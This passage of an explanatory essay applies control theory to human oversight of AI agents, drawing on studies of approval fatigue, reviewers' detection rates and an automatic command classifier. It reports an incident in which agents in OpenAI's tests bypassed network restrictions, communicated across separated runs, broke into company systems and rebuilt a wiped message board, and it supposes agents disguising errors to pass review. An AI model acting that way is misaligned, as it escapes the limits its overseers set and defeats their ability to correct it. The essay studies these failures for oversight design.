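If the agent gains by acting alone, the potential rises by the same amount, and the person's payoff rises by at least that much. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, because any gain for the agent is then an equal gain for the person.

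The guarantee takes the person's behaviour as given, so it does not rule out unsafe actions. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50. If the person always trusts the agent at a dangerous step, the agent carries out the unsafe action whether it asks or not. Both players then avoid the 0.1 penalty if the agent stops asking, and the theorem holds even though the unsafe action goes ahead.

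It also depends on how closely the two players' rewards match. If each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − d), where d is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. With κ at 0.1 and d at 0.99, that is 40, not far below the loss from an unsafe action.

Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game in simulated office and household tasks. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the overseer intervened 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, these rates fell to 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. But a model played the human overseer, and the simulation made every joint intervention safe. The test shows that two models can learn when to coordinate, but not whether a person would notice the danger.

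Other frameworks use control theory's terms without its proofs. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes the user's intent as a setpoint and proposes a safety function V that the agent's loop must decrease. CASE imposes this decrease as a rule, whereas an engineer writing a Lyapunov proof would derive it from the machine's equations. If V has not fallen after a set number of attempts, control passes to a fallback program or a person. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but it doesn't show that the agent will recover or that the fallback will work.

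One part of CASE has a simple mathematical basis. If each failure in a group of agents causes k further failures on average, and k stays below 1, the expected total number of failures, including the first, is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. The small-gain condition uses the same geometric series. A company would still have to measure k under realistic load, since agents that share a model or a memory may fail together.

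### An illustration: how often to review

The effect of review frequency is easiest to see in a made-up example. Suppose an agent's error grows by a factor r at each step, and a person reviews the work every N steps and removes a fraction c of the error. From one review to the next, the size of the error changes by the factor

|1 − c| × r^N

The error shrinks only if each cycle of growth and correction multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the error grows by 2 per cent per step (r = 1.02), a reviewer who removes half of it each time can wait up to 35 steps between corrections. A reviewer who overcorrects, removing 1.8 times the error (c = 1.8), leaves an error 80 per cent as large in the opposite direction and can wait only 11 steps. If c is above 2, the error grows however short the interval between corrections.

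A designer should stay well below the limit, because agents also make new errors. If each step adds one unit of new error and each review removes half the accumulated error, the error just before a review settles at about 28 units with reviews every 10 steps, 95 with reviews every 20 steps, and 430 with reviews every 30.

Delay shortens the interval further. Suppose the reviewer's correction is half the error they saw, but takes effect 10 steps later. The error grows by 22 per cent in the meantime, so the correction leaves 72 per cent of the original error instead of 50 per cent. The longest safe interval falls from 35 steps to 26.

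### What people approve, interrupt and miss

Researchers now have data on some of these quantities, mainly from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted 4.5 per cent of its turns. After another 45.7 per cent, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical users. The pushback figure relies on classification by a language model.

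These users made about ten corrections after a turn had ended for every one they made during it. The wait was usually short, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. If a step in the illustration takes 20 seconds, a 55-minute turn lasts 165 steps and the error grows 26-fold. The reviewer would then have to remove between 96 and 104 per cent of the error for it to shrink overall.

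People scrutinise some requests much more than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the low rejection rate does not by itself show that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

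Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making the classifier its default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

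The testers added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. A second reviewer adds less protection than its own detection rate suggests when both tend to miss the same cases.

People also often miss defects when they have time to inspect the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people used an agent to write short Python programs. Some programs contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

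A visible failure seemed to restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a program failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 defects were spread across only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The illustration can show what such detection rates would mean for review intervals. Suppose a reviewer either notices the error and removes all of it, or misses it completely. If p is the chance of noticing, the average error changes by the factor (1 − p) × r^N. With r still at 1.02:

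| Reviewer | Chance of noticing | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2 steps |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 9 steps |
| Programmers facing silent defects | 39% | 25 steps |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 111 steps |

The rates come from different tasks, and none of these studies measured r, so the intervals are not recommendations. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has the same chance of noticing it next time. Under that assumption, even a tired reviewer can control the error by checking every step. But a person who confidently misunderstands a requirement may miss the same defect at every review.

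Users often prefer fewer reviews. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred to check at key milestones. The most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching for trouble, which lengthens N and makes it more important that they notice problems.

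### When the delay is in understanding

A person can see a problem long before understanding what it means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents in the company's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

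Observation was therefore fairly quick, and most of the delay came before the decision. More frequent alerts would not necessarily have helped, because the engineers already had a signal they did not know how to interpret. OpenAI's first intervention was to rebuild the service the agents had been using and wipe their message board, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

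The incident is a single case, so it does not establish a typical delay for AI oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. For a control loop, the time from the first sign of a problem to an effective stop would also be useful.

### Limiting the person also protects a faulty agent

To guard against mistaken or malicious corrections, a designer may limit how much one review can change. Suppose the limit is B units and reviews come every 10 steps. If the agent is sound and removes 2 per cent of its error per step, a reviewer who always pushes the full B units the wrong way can hold the error at about 5.5B just after each review. If the agent is faulty and its error grows by 2 per cent per step, a reviewer who always corrects by the full B units can recover only if the error just after a review is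 below about 4.6B.

Halving the limit halves both the harm that a bad reviewer can do to a sound agent and the faults that a good reviewer can repair. The driver's authority had the same two effects. To choose a good limit, a designer has to judge whether the person or the agent is more likely to be wrong.

One option is to limit how far a person can steer the agent without limiting their power to stop it. A mistaken stop wastes work, but it does not push the agent towards a new goal. This limit only helps if stopping is safe, which depends on what the agent was doing.

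### Design advice and its support

**The human needs enough authority to stop the system.** The proofs strongly support this, since no skill can make up for too little authority over a diverging system. The evidence from AI is mostly argument and example. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that having a takeover button does not prove effective control. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to name the person who can stop a system and to show that someone has used or tested the stop. A test should measure how long the stop takes and whether the agent's delegated tasks also end.

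**Keeping the delay short** also has strong mathematical support, and the OpenAI incident shows that long delays occur. But asking for approval more often is a doubtful way to shorten the delay, because tired testers rarely noticed a dangerous command. It may be better for people to review plans, which they already question more often, and leave routine commands to an automatic check. Anthropic's trial supports the automatic check, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

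**Limits on the total effect.** The 737 MAX showed how small permitted movements can add up. Claude Code has limited protection against this. It returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The rule catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it doesn't count harm from actions the classifier allows. A limit on total spending, deleted files or messages sent would cover some of that harm. It is also unclear how well the user will perform after the handover. Testers rarely caught dangerous commands late in a session, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were more alert just after a visible failure. There is therefore good support for the principle of limiting the total effect, but only weak support for any particular number.

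**A safe state on disengagement.** An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, just as an autopilot that disconnects abruptly may leave an aircraft out of balance. The agent should save recoverable versions and divide risky work into steps that it can finish or undo. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) adds that users must be able to see clearly when automation has resumed. In its example, a driver pauses an automatic parking system until a group of children has passed. Aviation accidents give this advice fairly strong support, but the AI sources here rely on design reasoning rather than trials.

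The person overseeing an AI agent has to compare its work with a reference that the agent did not produce and cannot change. If an agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Uzun and Yildiz's filter worked in simulation because a fault in the assistance could not move the limits. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a specification written before the work begins, or tests that the agent can neither read nor change. The reference itself can be wrong, and the silent defects show that even an independent test fails if it covers too little. This advice rests on a close analogy and some indirect evidence.

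### Where the analogy fails

The equations describe errors that grow or shrink gradually, whereas an agent can delete a database in one step. A later correction cannot undo this unless a backup exists, so a low average error does not rule out serious harm. If a classifier blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands and an agent attempts ten, the probability that at least one gets through is about 69 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. A barrier around forbidden states is a better model for such decisions, though it still depends on recognising the forbidden action. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and users who want to take them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

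Feedback also can't correct errors that nobody observes. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written all the code or only part of it. Yet when the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent correction evidently did not remove every kind of error, since users could correct only the faults they saw.

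The person's response also changes. The pilots McRuer and Krendel studied adjusted their gain to keep the whole loop stable. Supervisors of AI may make the loop less stable, because each success gives them a reason to check less. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on research on automation to argue that its long use also erodes the skills overseers need. They also warn of a further loop, in which developers train new models on the responses of inattentive users. If those users approve bad work, training can teach the models to produce more of it.

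Finally, unlike a gust of wind disturbing a car, an agent may adapt to its overseer. An agent rewarded for approved work could learn to make its errors look acceptable. Worst-case proofs remain valid against such an agent as long as it cannot break their assumptions, because they cover every input within the stated limits. Measured detection rates are less reliable. Anthropic's testers missed most clearly dangerous commands, and an agent that disguised its commands might lower the detection rate further. The OpenAI agents also got around network restrictions meant to limit their authority. Designers therefore have to test whether the limits themselves hold against an agent that is trying to escape them.
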